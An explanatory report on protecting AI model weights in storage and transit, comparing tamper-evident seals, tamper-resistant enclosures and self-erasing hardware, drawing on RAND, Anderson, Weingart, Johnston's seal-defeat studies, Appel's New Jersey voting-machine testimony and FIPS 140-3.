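# Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-responsive protection of AI model weights in storage and transit

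## What do the three kinds of protection do, and why are model weights hard to protect?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Developers store them as files, and anyone who has the files, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies publish their weights. Others, such as Anthropic, keep them on machines they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Once users hold the weights themselves, a developer's safeguards become "effectively meaningless", according to the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, quoted in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026).

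A closed model stays closed only as long as nobody copies its weights. Someone could copy them over a network, or physically, by opening a server, intercepting a parcel or briefly borrowing a drive. Three kinds of protection guard against physical access. Tamper-evident protection makes interference visible, tamper-resistant protection makes it slow and expensive, and tamper-responsive protection makes the device destroy its own secrets.

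### The file and its size

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of building it. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and computing power to run it. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and said a skilled thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

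It is hard to say how often this has happened. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Alper (2026), in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported for Reuters that only a few thefts of weights by malicious actors are publicly known. Most of the evidence about physical protection therefore comes from older fields, mainly banking hardware and military cipher keys.

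The size of the file is a matter of multiplication. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

RAND treated the large size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because moving terabytes out over a network takes time and gives monitoring staff a chance to notice. One of its proposals caps a server's output at 400 kilobytes an hour, a rate at which 2 TB would take five million hours, or about 570 years. The cap would not apply to a drive that someone carries out of the building. At 500 megabytes a second, copying 2 TB to a drive takes 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour.

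A thief may not need the whole file either. Models cut down to four bits per weight still perform decently, so RAND advises defenders to plan for the smaller size, which is 500 gigabytes (GB) for a trillion parameters. Many models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, a design called mixture of experts, and a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND's rule of thumb is to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the stored size, or 200 GB for the 2 TB model.

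### Stored, moving and in use

Weights exist in three states. Weights at rest are stored on a drive or a backup. Weights in transit are moving through a cable or in a parcel. Weights in use are in the working memory of the processors that run the model. Weights on a drive in a delivery van are both at rest and in transit, so whatever protects them has to travel with the drive.

In each state, an owner wants confidentiality, meaning that nobody unauthorised can read the weights, and integrity, meaning that nobody has altered them unnoticed. A thief who copies the file breaks only confidentiality, while a saboteur who changes some of the weights may break only integrity. RAND's online guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists a replica of the model, worse performance and targeted attacks as possible results of theft or alteration. Theft is the harder case for tamper protection because an owner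 who discovers altered weights can restore a clean copy, but restoring a copy does not undo a theft.

Encryption protects weights in the first two states. It turns readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext) that only a holder of the key can turn back. A 256-bit key is one of roughly 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many for anyone to try. A thief who has only the ciphertext cannot use the weights, provided that the cipher is sound, the key is random and no readable copy exists elsewhere. The owner then has to guard the 32-byte key instead of the 2 TB file, which is about 60 billion times larger.

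Mainstream advice follows this logic. RAND grades the protection of weights on five security levels, from SL1 against amateur attackers to SL5 against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Even at SL2, RAND calls for 256-bit encryption of stored weights, keys in a dedicated management system and no unencrypted weights on public channels. Thiergart and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a standard for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises encrypting weights at rest and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores and uses cryptographic keys inside a protected boundary.

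A 32-byte key is easier to guard than two terabytes of weights, but it is also easier to steal because it fits on a scrap of paper. The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020) describes several ways people could get banks' master keys without breaking a cipher. Early hardware security modules read their master keys from removable memory chips, which staff could take home and read, or from numbers that someone typed in from a sheet. Banks then split each master key into two or three parts and gave the parts to different departments, but managers often handed all of them to the maintenance engineer to save effort. One dishonest engineer had managers type the parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke. Anderson also found a cash machine's master keys on paper in a bank branch's correspondence file, where any of the staff could look them up.

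Weights are harder to protect in use, because a processor has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. According to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the unencrypted data is exposed in working memory during processing. The key may be exposed there too. Anderson warns that some security chips only limit how often a person can guess the disk password, then copy the disk's master key into main memory once the guess is right.

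The remedy experts favoured most in RAND's interviews was confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and its operator. RAND wants the key to exist only inside the TEE and the code there to output only the model's answers. In mid-2024, it noted that the versions then available for graphics processors, the chips that run large models, had no protection against physical attack. Encrypting a drive protects the weights while it is shipped to a data centre, but they become readable again once they are decrypted there.

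### Three kinds of protection

The standard definitions of the three kinds of protection come from *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a 2000 survey by the IBM engineer Steve Weingart. He considers physical security good if an attack is unlikely to succeed and likely to be detected, either during the attempt or afterwards. The three kinds of protection differ in how well they serve each of these aims.

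A tamper-resistant device takes more time, skill or money to break into. Weingart compares it to a bank vault and gives the thick steel case of a cash machine as an example. He adds that thieves had recently begun to tow whole machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles, so a case that was resistant enough ten years earlier might no longer be. An owner who relies on resistance alone may also discover a theft late, or never, if the thief neatly replaces what he cut away.

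A tamper-responsive device detects interference and responds immediately, usually by erasing its secrets, which engineers call zeroization. Weingart compares it to a burglar alarm. The device doesn't need to be heavy or bulky, so it suits portable equipment.

A tamper-evident device only leaves a sign of tampering that an inspector can find later. Examples include paint that bleeds a second colour when scratched, a brittle case that cracks, and tape that tears when removed. Weingart says the owner must have a schedule of inspections and keep to it, because a torn seal is useful only if someone sees it.

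Usage is looser outside Weingart's survey. Anderson uses "tamper resistance" for the whole field, including bank cards, HSMs that wipe their keys when someone lifts the lid, and Russian code pads on cellulose nitrate that would burn furiously if lit. He also describes the top grade of FIPS 140-1, a US government standard for cryptographic devices whose current version is FIPS 140-3, as the highest level of tamper resistance, although the first commercial product to reach that grade erases its keys. A buyer who reads "tamper-resistant" on a data sheet cannot tell from the word alone whether the product has a hard shell, an erasing circuit or both. Some devices are also borderline, such as a coating that ruins a chip when someone strips it off. It destroys the chip without any sensor detecting the attack, and Weingart classes it as resistance.

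The IBM 4758, the first top-grade device, combined all three kinds of protection. Weingart was on the team that built it. A small circuit board at its centre held the keys in battery-powered memory. Metal shielding surrounded the board, and a thin flexible sheet with zig-zag conducting lines surrounded the shielding. A circuit continuously measured the lines' electrical resistance. If a drill or probe broke or shorted a line, the circuit cut power to the key memory and connected its supply pin to ground, which erased the keys. Other sensors detected abnormal voltage, cold and radiation, each of which can make a memory chip retain its contents. The engineers then cast the whole assembly in hard resin that was chemically similar to the conducting lines, so that an attacker would struggle to find them. The resin made the device tamper-resistant, and cutting into it should also leave marks as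 evidence of tampering. The tamper response came from the sheet and the circuit that monitored it.

Layers of protection work better together than alone. Weingart gives the example of an attack that takes several days against a tamper-resistant or tamper-responsive device with a tamper-evident outer layer. A regular inspection may find marks on that layer while the owner still has time to act before the attacker finishes. Anderson describes an opponent this would catch, a maintenance engineer who disables an HSM's sensors on one visit and extracts the keys on the next. An inspection between the two visits could save the keys, but one after the second visit could only show that they had been taken.

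### One drive, opened, copied and returned

Suppose a drive holds 2 TB of encrypted weights, and the key sits in a small chip inside the same case. A thief takes the drive for an evening, opens the case, copies what he can, closes the case and returns the drive.

| Protection | During the evening | What the thief keeps | What the owner can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal (tamper-evident) | The seal tears; copying goes ahead | The ciphertext, and the key if he can read the chip | That someone opened the case, if anyone inspects it |
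| Hard case (tamper-resistant) | Getting in takes hours instead of minutes | Nothing if he runs out of time; otherwise the same as with a seal | Possibly nothing, if he repairs the damage |
| Erasing circuit (tamper-responsive) | Sensors trip and the circuit wipes the key | The ciphertext without a key | That the drive no longer unlocks |

The erasing circuit wipes the 32-byte key rather than the 2 TB of encrypted weights. Wiping the key takes a moment, while overwriting the weights at 500 megabytes a second would take over an hour and need a steady power supply. Destroying the key, known as cryptographic erasure, makes the ciphertext useless only if no other copy of the key survives. Owners usually keep a copy, since otherwise a false alarm would make the shipment unusable. Stolen ciphertext therefore remains a risk for as long as the thief might obtain that copy.

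A seal is much more useful if the owner sends the decryption key separately after the drive arrives, rather than storing it on the drive. The recipient inspects the seal first, and if it is torn, the owner withholds the key. The owner can also encrypt the original weights again under a new key, ship them on a new drive and destroy every copy of the old key, which leaves anything the thief copied unreadable. Detecting the tampering protects the weights in this case only because it happens before anyone releases the key.

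A seal can also only show that someone opened the case. If the drive's ordinary connector gives access to the ciphertext, a thief can copy it through a cable without opening the case, and the seal will still be intact at inspection.

### Why a copy is final

A thief can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original unchanged. Weingart traces the rise of computer tamper protection to the fact that information can be stolen without anything going missing, unlike the cash, jewellery and bonds that guards and vaults once protected. After a thief copies the weights from the borrowed drive, the drive still holds the same 2 TB, bit for bit, so any integrity test on the file will find nothing wrong. Signs of the theft can only be outside the file, in the case, the seal, the access log or hours that nobody can account for.

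The owner of a stolen model can't recall it, or replace it the way people replace stolen keys. After the Walker family had sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years, Anderson writes, engineers tried to reduce the street value of such material to zero. They accepted either a tamper-resistant carrier, from which nobody could readily extract the key, or a tamper-evident one, which made extraction obvious. Tamper evidence was enough because a navy that knows a key has leaked can stop using it. But an enemy who recorded messages already protected by that key can still read them. Model weights are more like those messages than like the key, because a thief can keep using them after the owner discovers the theft.

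Encrypting the weights with a new key protects the owner's copies from then on but has no effect on a plaintext copy a thief already has. Replacing the model requires another training run, and the stolen one keeps working. The stolen model will lose commercial value as better models appear, but any ability it had to help with something dangerous will remain.

### Automatic and organisational response

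People often describe a seal as detection without a response, but "response" can mean two things. It can be automatic, where the device itself acts, such as by wiping a key, or organisational, where people act after finding a sign of tampering, such as by withholding a key or quarantining a machine. Weingart makes the same distinction when he writes that equipment with staff nearby may only need to sound an alarm, while isolated equipment has to erase its data because outside help may not arrive.

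A sealed drive has no automatic response to tampering, but its owner can still respond effectively by withholding the key if an inspection finds signs of it. An HSM in a locked cabinet can wipe its keys automatically, even if nobody reads its log for a month. Only a seal that nobody inspects, or whose inspections lead to no action, has neither kind of response. Such a seal may still deter a covert attacker, who needs to stay undetected, but not an overt one, who accepts being noticed.

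A tamper-responsive circuit can act in time to stop an attack, but harmless conditions can also set it off. Anderson notes that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, enough to trigger devices that erase themselves when frozen, and his group has bought cryptographic modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. People can judge whether something is an attack, but only if they understand what they are looking at. Banks used to send a guard into the computer room with the maintenance engineer, expecting the guard to notice any cutting or drilling. Anderson thinks it is too much to expect a guard on the minimum wage to make sure that a specialist uses only some of his tools to repair an exotic machine.

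## How do seals reveal tampering, and how often are they defeated?

A seal is easy to break but hard to put back unnoticed. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), the physicist Roger Johnston objects to calling seals "tamper-proof" or "tamper-resistant", because many break easily and a seal that nobody could disturb would have no tampering to record. Johnston led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later worked at Argonne, another US government laboratory. By 2006 his team had spent 15 years finding ways to defeat seals.

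### Sealing and inspecting

The seal is only one part of a sealing procedure. The owner chooses a feature that identifies the seal, usually a serial number, and records it along with the container the seal belongs to. Someone then applies the seal. Later, an inspector looks for damage and compares that feature with the record. Someone must then decide whether anything unusual means tampering and what to do about it.

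An inspector needs to check a seal for damage and compare its number with a record that a thief could not have changed. Suppose a technician closes a drive's case with seal number 4417. If a thief cuts the seal and fits a new one, the new seal will be undamaged but have the wrong number, so an inspector who only looks for damage will miss the swap. Reading only the number isn't enough either, because the thief might remove seal 4417 and put it back.

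Appel (2011), in *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, lists eight conditions for a seal to give effective protection:

1. The seal is in place whenever an attacker can reach the container.
2. The attacker cannot get in without removing the seal.
3. Removing the seal and putting it back is difficult.
4. Replacing it with a different seal is difficult.
5. The owner keeps organised records of the seals and protects them from tampering.
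6. Inspectors regularly check the seals against the records.
7. The inspectors have training on each kind of seal.
8. Someone acts on whatever they report.

Appel expects the seals to be ineffective if any one condition fails. Only the third and fourth conditions depend mainly on how the seal is made.

An inspector can mistakenly accept a seal that someone has attacked or reject one that nobody has touched. Johnston and Garcia explain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Inspectors are often reluctant to raise an alarm because a false accusation has serious consequences. Johnston and Garcia think frequent false alarms may be acceptable when the sealed items are cheap and easy to discard. A drive of encrypted weights may qualify if its owner can send another.

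### From sticky tape to optical fibre

Johnston estimates that more than 5,000 types of modern seal exist. Adhesive seals are tapes and labels that tear, or leave a printed warning behind, when someone peels them off. How well they work depends on the surface. Appel notes that tape may hold well on cardboard but lift easily from a steel cabinet. A good inspection may involve peeling the tape off and replacing it, since tape that someone has already lifted tends to stick less firmly.

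Mechanical seals close in one direction and are supposed to open only when broken. They include plastic straps, loops of wire and metal caps that snap over a screw. Barrier seals, common on cargo containers, combine a seal with a lock and can withstand hundreds or thousands of pounds of force.

An electronic fibre-optic seal regularly sends a pulse of light through a cable looped through the container's latch. If the pulse fails to return, the seal registers that someone has cut or disconnected the cable. Other fibre-optic seals need no power. The owner photographs the end of a bundle of fibres, and an inspector later photographs it again and compares the pictures, which differ if someone has cut or replaced the bundle.

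The photographs record a pattern that is hard to reproduce, unlike a serial number, which anyone with the right equipment can print or stamp. Other random surfaces, such as glitter set in varnish over a screw, work the same way. This makes a replacement seal much easier to detect, provided the thief cannot swap the first photograph and someone compares the pictures carefully. It does not help if the thief can open the case at a point the seal does not cover. Johnston does not report separate test results for seals of this kind.

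### Four kinds of failure

Johnston counts at least 105 general ways to defeat a seal. An owner mainly needs to know what the inspector would see after such an attack and what could reveal it.

| Failure | What the inspector finds | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The seal is replaced | An undamaged seal that is not the original | A feature that is hard to copy, checked against a protected record |
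| The seal is opened without a trace | The original seal, apparently untouched | A deeper examination by someone who knows the likely attacks |
| The seal is bypassed | The original seal, really untouched | Evidence from elsewhere, such as marks on another part of the case |
| The seal is never properly inspected | Nothing, because nobody looks closely | Proof that the inspector did the check |

Johnston's team counts a seal as defeated if it can remove the seal and reseal the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Tearing a seal off does not count, because an inspector would notice. The team's figures also exclude containers that a thief could enter without touching the seal, and seals that nobody checks.

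### The Los Alamos tests

An early study by Johnston and Garcia, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported that they had learned to defeat all 94 seals they examined. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) described 289 attacks that defeated all 198 seals tested. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) raised the totals to 393 attacks and 244 seals, all of them defeated. The table gives the 2006 paper's figures for the fastest attack on each seal.

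| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The attack times are for one person who had practised the attack and used widely available tools. They exclude the time spent practising, which was often much longer than the time spent devising the attack. Even so, none of the seals, including those used in nuclear work, required high technology to defeat.

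Expensive seals took hardly any longer to defeat. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but price accounted for only about 1% of the variation in defeat time (a correlation of 0.10). On average, each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds. Johnston's explanation is that electronic seals have more parts to attack and that inspectors trust the electronic reader too much, believing its report that a seal is good even when the seal is visibly damaged.

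These figures are much better evidence about how easily people can attack seals than about how often inspectors miss an attack. The team required each attack to get past the inspection procedure that people actually used for that seal, or the manufacturer's recommended one if the team had no particular user in mind. Where neither existed, the team devised a procedure it considered typical. But only 7% of the 393 attacks, about 28, went through rigorous blind tests with the seals' users or inspectors, and another 7% went through informal tests. Nobody tested whether inspectors would spot the other 86%, made up of 22% that users agreed would work after watching a demonstration, 30% that they agreed would work after a briefing, and 34% for which the team relied on its own judgement.

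The tests that did take place may have made inspectors look better than they normally are. Johnston and Garcia say that managers often sent their best inspectors, who knew they were being tested and were unusually alert. But the team also had an interest in the outcome, because it was developing its own seals, which it considered better.

A more thorough inspection would catch many of the attacks. Johnston and Garcia sort defeats into four grades by the most thorough inspection they survive: the usual one, an unusually careful look at the outside, an examination of the opened seal, or state-of-the-art forensic analysis. They put about 15% of the 289 attacks in the top grade because they knew of no method that could detect them. Known methods might therefore reveal the other 85%, though in some cases only in a laboratory.

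The sample covered a broad range of government and commercial seals, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports that over half were in use for critical applications. It is unclear how well the sample represents the seals in use, because its 244 seals are less than 5% of the types Johnston thinks exist, and his articles do not explain how the team chose them. The results are also about two decades old. They support the claim that most seals of that period were easy to defeat under ordinary inspection, but they do not give a failure rate for a new seal checked by a trained inspector.

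In a separate test at a conference on security seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify by eye which food and drug packages had been tampered with. One of the team's undergraduate students had carried out the attacks quickly with readily available tools. The experts did no better than chance.

### New Jersey's voting machines

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, studied seals in daily use as an expert witness in a New Jersey lawsuit. The case concerned whether the state could constitutionally hold elections on machines that kept no paper record of each vote. The machines, called the AVC Advantage, stored their vote-counting program on three replaceable chips behind a metal cover. Someone could make a machine miscount in election after election by swapping one chip, which took less than seven minutes when there were no seals.

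The voting machine's cover had a hole for a seal, marked "DO NOT REMOVE", but Appel found no seal there on machines from two counties in 2004 and 2008. The only seal was a plastic strap on the removable cartridge that stored the votes. On one county's machines, the strap was so flexible that he could bypass it, taking off the cover with the strap still in place. Poll workers cut the strap on election night, and the machine then stood in a public building for several days until a truck collected it.

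A replacement strap would have been easy to get. One seal from a county with about 800 machines had the number 0000585, which suggested to Appel that the manufacturer started each batch at zero. If so, anyone who ordered a batch could receive the same numbers.

Inspection was no better. Poll workers were supposed to write down the number of each strap, but in a sample of 50 reports from February 2008, only half included a number. That November, Appel and a team of observers watched five precincts close their polls, and in two, workers left the seals on the floor. Poll workers did not have the list of correct numbers, so they could not have recognised a replacement. They had two hours of training for election day, none of it specific to seals. No county clerk refused to certify an election because seal numbers were missing.

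When the court asked in September 2008 how the state would secure the machines for November's presidential election, the state responded with more seals: a cap over one of the cover's screws, a wire seal and adhesive tape. Appel, who called himself an amateur, defeated all of them with simple tools. He defeated the wire seal in 50 seconds on his first attempt on a real machine, and removed the tape in two minutes without making its warning appear. Only the cap's top was numbered, so he could destroy the base, fit a new one and put the original top back.

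The state abandoned those seals in December and proposed four different ones. Appel spent about two days designing and making tools, then removed and replaced the whole set in front of the judge in less than 45 minutes. He also handed her two padlock-shaped seals, one of which he had already opened. She said she could see no difference. According to her written opinion, the marks were visible afterwards, though subtle. Her experience counts against that seal, but it also supports training inspectors, since someone who knew where to look could have found the marks.

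In March 2009 the state moved to six kinds of seal in nine places and added glue to some of them. Johnston defeated these seals too. He testified that he had never seen so many on one system, and that even high-security work such as nuclear safeguards used three at most. He thought the extra seals made the machines less secure because inspectors could not give each one enough attention. One new tape was so sticky that the state's director of elections ruined nine pieces before he applied one successfully, and its residue could hide later tampering unless maintenance staff removed it with hazardous solvents.

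The judge accepted much of this. In February 2010 she ordered the state to write a procedure for using its seals, with training for inspectors and proper records of serial numbers. The state missed the July deadline. In September its plan still did not specify which seals it would use, and the court gave it another ten days.

Appel thought the court was too optimistic about what a better procedure could achieve. Other researchers had shown that someone could alter the machine's front voting panel, which no seal protected, or take control of the machine through an unsealed cartridge port. Maintenance staff also had to remove the cover every year or two to change batteries, so they could reach the chips while the seals were legitimately off.

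Not all of this applies to model weights. Appel says that seals can be effective on a container designed for them, over a limited time, against attackers with limited access, in an organisation with good reason to report problems. A sealed case of encrypted drives on a two-day journey is much closer to those conditions than a voting machine that spends years in warehouses and school halls. The owner of the weights also wants to know about tampering, whereas election officials may not want to, and the public must be able to trust an election inspection too. Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011) argues that witnesses from the political parties and the public would therefore need training on the particular seals, which its author had never known anyone to attempt.

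### Do training, surprise and layers help?

People who sell or use seals reply that these failures come from using seals badly. American Casting & Manufacturing's *How Tamper Evident Security Seals Help Shippers Detect and Stop Cargo Theft* argues that a seal gives trained staff the evidence they need to investigate and act. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, and it made the caps that Appel defeated. But Johnston's team also defends seals. DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it* reports that the team calls it a common myth that seals have no value because all of them can be defeated.

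The team's figures partly support the advocates. Johnston says that 60% of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, and another 27% have feasible but more difficult ones. Most of these countermeasures change how people install and inspect the seal. For example, inspectors can compare a seal side by side with a genuine one, and companies can dispose of used seals so that nobody collects them for parts. But Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found that simple improvements were "almost never implemented". Johnston and Garcia describe managers who are alarmed by a weakness, relax when they hear that it is easy to fix, and then never fix it.

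The benefit of training inspectors is less clear. Johnston's published totals do not compare trained inspectors with untrained ones on the same seals. The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment in which his team counterfeited ancient-style clay seal impressions. Volunteers with no instruction in spotting fakes were wrong nearly a third of the time and called far too many impressions counterfeit. The fakes were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals, so someone who knew to compare sizes would have had a reliable test, but the experiment did not test volunteers who knew this.

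Even an expert may struggle to tell that a seal has been peeled. In Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*, the computer security researcher Avi Rubin says that after experimenting with tamper-evident tape, he could recognise a peeled piece only "with great effort and concentration". He did not see election judges taking that much care.

If a thief can reseal a case perfectly, a surprise inspection helps only if it happens while the seal is off, which in Appel's courtroom demonstration would have been a window of less than 45 minutes. Varying how thorough inspections are may be more useful than varying when they happen. If the owner sometimes sends a seal to a laboratory, the thief has to prepare for forensic analysis every time, and only about 15% of the attacks that Johnston and Garcia graded were good enough to withstand it. This is an inference from their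 grades, and they did not test it as a policy.

Appel's demonstration gives a rough measure of how much delay layered seals add. The state's second set of seals raised the time to swap a chip from seven minutes to at most 45, for an attacker who was new to some of the seals. That delay could matter in a building where a guard passes every half hour, but not in an empty school over a weekend. More layers also take more work to inspect. Johnston concludes that a modest seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used poorly.

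### Seals that erase the proof

Johnston's team believes conventional seals have a basic design flaw. They have to preserve the sign of tampering until someone inspects them, which gives the attacker time to repair the damage or fit a replacement. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret showing that nobody has opened the container and erase it as soon as someone does.

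One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and uses about $8 worth of parts. When the owner switches it on, it picks a secret key from 65,535 possibilities. Every minute it calculates a two-letter code from the key and the time, but displays nothing. When a sensor detects light, the seal erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute. The owner, who knows the key, can calculate the correct code. If a thief opened the container on Tuesday, the display still shows Tuesday's time when the owner opens it on Friday. To hide the theft, the thief would have to make the display show the correct code for the time the owner opens the container.

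The code has two letters, each one of 13, so there are 169 possible codes and a guess has a 0.59% chance of being right. The displayed code reveals little about the key, because roughly 400 different keys would produce it. A second code would narrow those to two or three, but the seal shows only one before it erases the key. Longer codes would be much harder to guess, with the chance falling to one in 4.3 billion for a four-byte secret.

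The design also deals with inspectors who claim to have checked a seal when they haven't. The owner does not tell the inspector the right answer, so the inspector can only report it by reading the seal. However, a flat battery also erases the secret, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that no electronic seal can reliably tell battery failure from tampering. Someone could also bypass the seal by reaching the contents without triggering a sensor. These seals were prototypes, and the performance claims come from their designers.

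### Nuclear containers and AI chips

Of the 244 seals in Johnston's sample, 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards, the most demanding use in the sample, and the team defeated those as well. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, had already found that few seals seemed to be designed for such work, though he thought better seals or better use could change the results. In Computerwoche's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices*, Michaud, a researcher who had worked with the Argonne team training international nuclear inspectors, says that containers for nuclear material use the same type of devices as commercial shipments. His colleague Schwettmann says people can discover tampering if they look and test for it, but that most seals get only a quick glance.

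*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes applying tamper evidence to the chips that train and run AI models. The system would let AI developers prove how they have used their chips without revealing how their models work. A small processor would monitor each chip, and a secure enclosure would protect both from physical interference. The design goals include rare false alarms and readiness for large-scale use by 2027. The report sets out design options, so it gives no defeat rate to compare with Johnston's.

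Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking how developers have used their chips. A developer who wanted to hide a large training run would have to tamper with many chips, and inspectors would probably find out. That risk deters a covert attacker, but an overt one could break the enclosure and keep using the chip. For promises about future use, they therefore want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before anyone can get around the controls or extract its secret keys. Unlike a developer hiding a large training run, a thief who wants the key to encrypted weights needs to open only one device.

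## How does tamper-resistant hardware delay an attacker?

Breaking into a tamper-resistant device takes time, money and skill, but it is seldom impossible. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-3, 2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that the main goal of a security design is to make any attack cost more than it could earn the attacker. That is harder to achieve for a model that cost $78 million to train than for a bank card.

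Delay helps only if someone notices the attack and stops it before the attacker gets in. Suppose a skilled thief needs ten hours to open a hard case. That is plenty of time if a guard passes every hour, but very little if the thief takes the device to his own workshop and already has a copy of the encrypted weights. The owner can't stop the key inside the device from decrypting that copy, so the case would have to hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

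Equipment costs less than it used to. In 1991, IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson calls this scheme a bit dated because outsiders can now rent a funded organisation's equipment. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rewire a chip with a precision of tens of nanometres, costs about $100 an hour. A hundred hours would cost $10,000, less than a seven-thousandth of that $78 million. Weingart warned in 2000 that the tiny scale of chips was protecting them less because many universities had the tools to work on them. Anderson writes that skilled reverse engineers are the scarce resource in reconstructing a chip's circuits.

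### From the rack to the chip

Locked rooms, racks and steel cases keep out people who aren't allowed near a server, but they do little against a technician with the keys. Weingart points out that someone may reasonably have access to the room without having any right to the information in the machine, so the inner layers have to work against people who are already in the room.

The next layer is potting, a block of hard, opaque resin that manufacturers cast around a device's core. An attacker has to cut or scrape through it to reach the circuits. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a patient attacker can do this without wrecking the components, although in theory the cutting should destroy them. The attacker can also use X-rays to locate the components before starting.

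Metal shielding helps protect against attacks that don't require cutting into the device. A working circuit emits radio signals and draws varying amounts of power, and an attacker can sometimes calculate a key from these. The IBM 4758 therefore had metal shielding and a filter on its power supply. Its designers put the shielding inside the sensing sheet so that nobody could cut a slot in the metal and use the slot as an antenna.

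Some chips have a coating of silicon carbide or boron nitride, which forces an attacker using an ion beam to work slowly. Working faster would let electrical charge build up and damage the chip.

These layers achieve little if the key leaves the chip in readable form, because the wires on a circuit board are much easier to reach. *SoK*, a 2025 review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, notes that the features an attacker must manipulate on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. Microsoft's first Xbox sent a decryption key across its board unprotected. Microsoft assumed that the wires carried data too fast for amateurs to record, but hackers recorded the key and published it. Most trusted platform modules (TPMs), small chips that can store a computer's disk encryption key, also pass keys to the processor unencrypted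 by default, and inexpensive equipment can capture them on the way.

The remedy is to keep keys on the chip and encrypt whatever leaves it. Data in working memory needs encryption too, because memory chips retain their contents for several seconds after losing power, and for longer when cold. Researchers showed in 2008 that they could chill a computer's memory, restart the machine and often read out its disk keys. If the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory, the same attack should yield only ciphertext. Two chips can also encrypt the link between them and check each other's identity. According to Harrison and colleagues, the attacker then has to attack the chip instead of the board, which takes rarer tools and more knowledge.

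Encryption only hides the data, so a processor also has to check that nobody has altered what it reads back or replaced it with an older copy. Both checks use extra memory and time.

### What the four levels of FIPS 140-3 require

FIPS 140-3 applies to cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that perform encryption and hold keys. It takes its physical requirements from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard, as corrected in 2015. In simplified form, that edition requires the following.

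| Level | Physical requirements | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | No special protection against tampering |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows signs of tampering, with seals or pick-resistant locks on any doors or covers | Evidence |
| 3 | A hard coating, hard potting or a strong case that an attacker will probably ruin the module by breaking; erasure of unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover or door; protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, or tests of their effects | Resistance, and a response at covers and doors |
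| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, with immediate erasure; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against deliberately induced faults | A response across the whole boundary |

A single-chip module can meet Level 4 with a hard coating whose removal destroys the chip, while a module with several chips needs a sensing enclosure. Level 3 offers less to a buyer who wants automatic erasure, because a Level 3 module with a removable lid has to erase its secrets when someone lifts the lid, but not necessarily when someone drills through the side.

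*Tamper Resistance* calls the gap between Levels 3 and 4 "huge" and says experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. IBM engineers had originally proposed six levels. The government adopted the first three, dropped the next two and made the sixth its Level 4. Vendors designed many of the better commercial products to fall in this gap, which the industry called "level 3.5" or "3+", although there is no certification for it.

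ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) replaced the 2012 edition in February 2025, adding some requirements and removing others. FIPS 140-3 does not make clear whether the new edition applies, because it names the 2012 text as its basis but also states that the latest edition of the referenced document applies. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, updated in March 2025, still refers to the 2012 edition, so the 2012 edition is the safer guide to what an existing certificate means.

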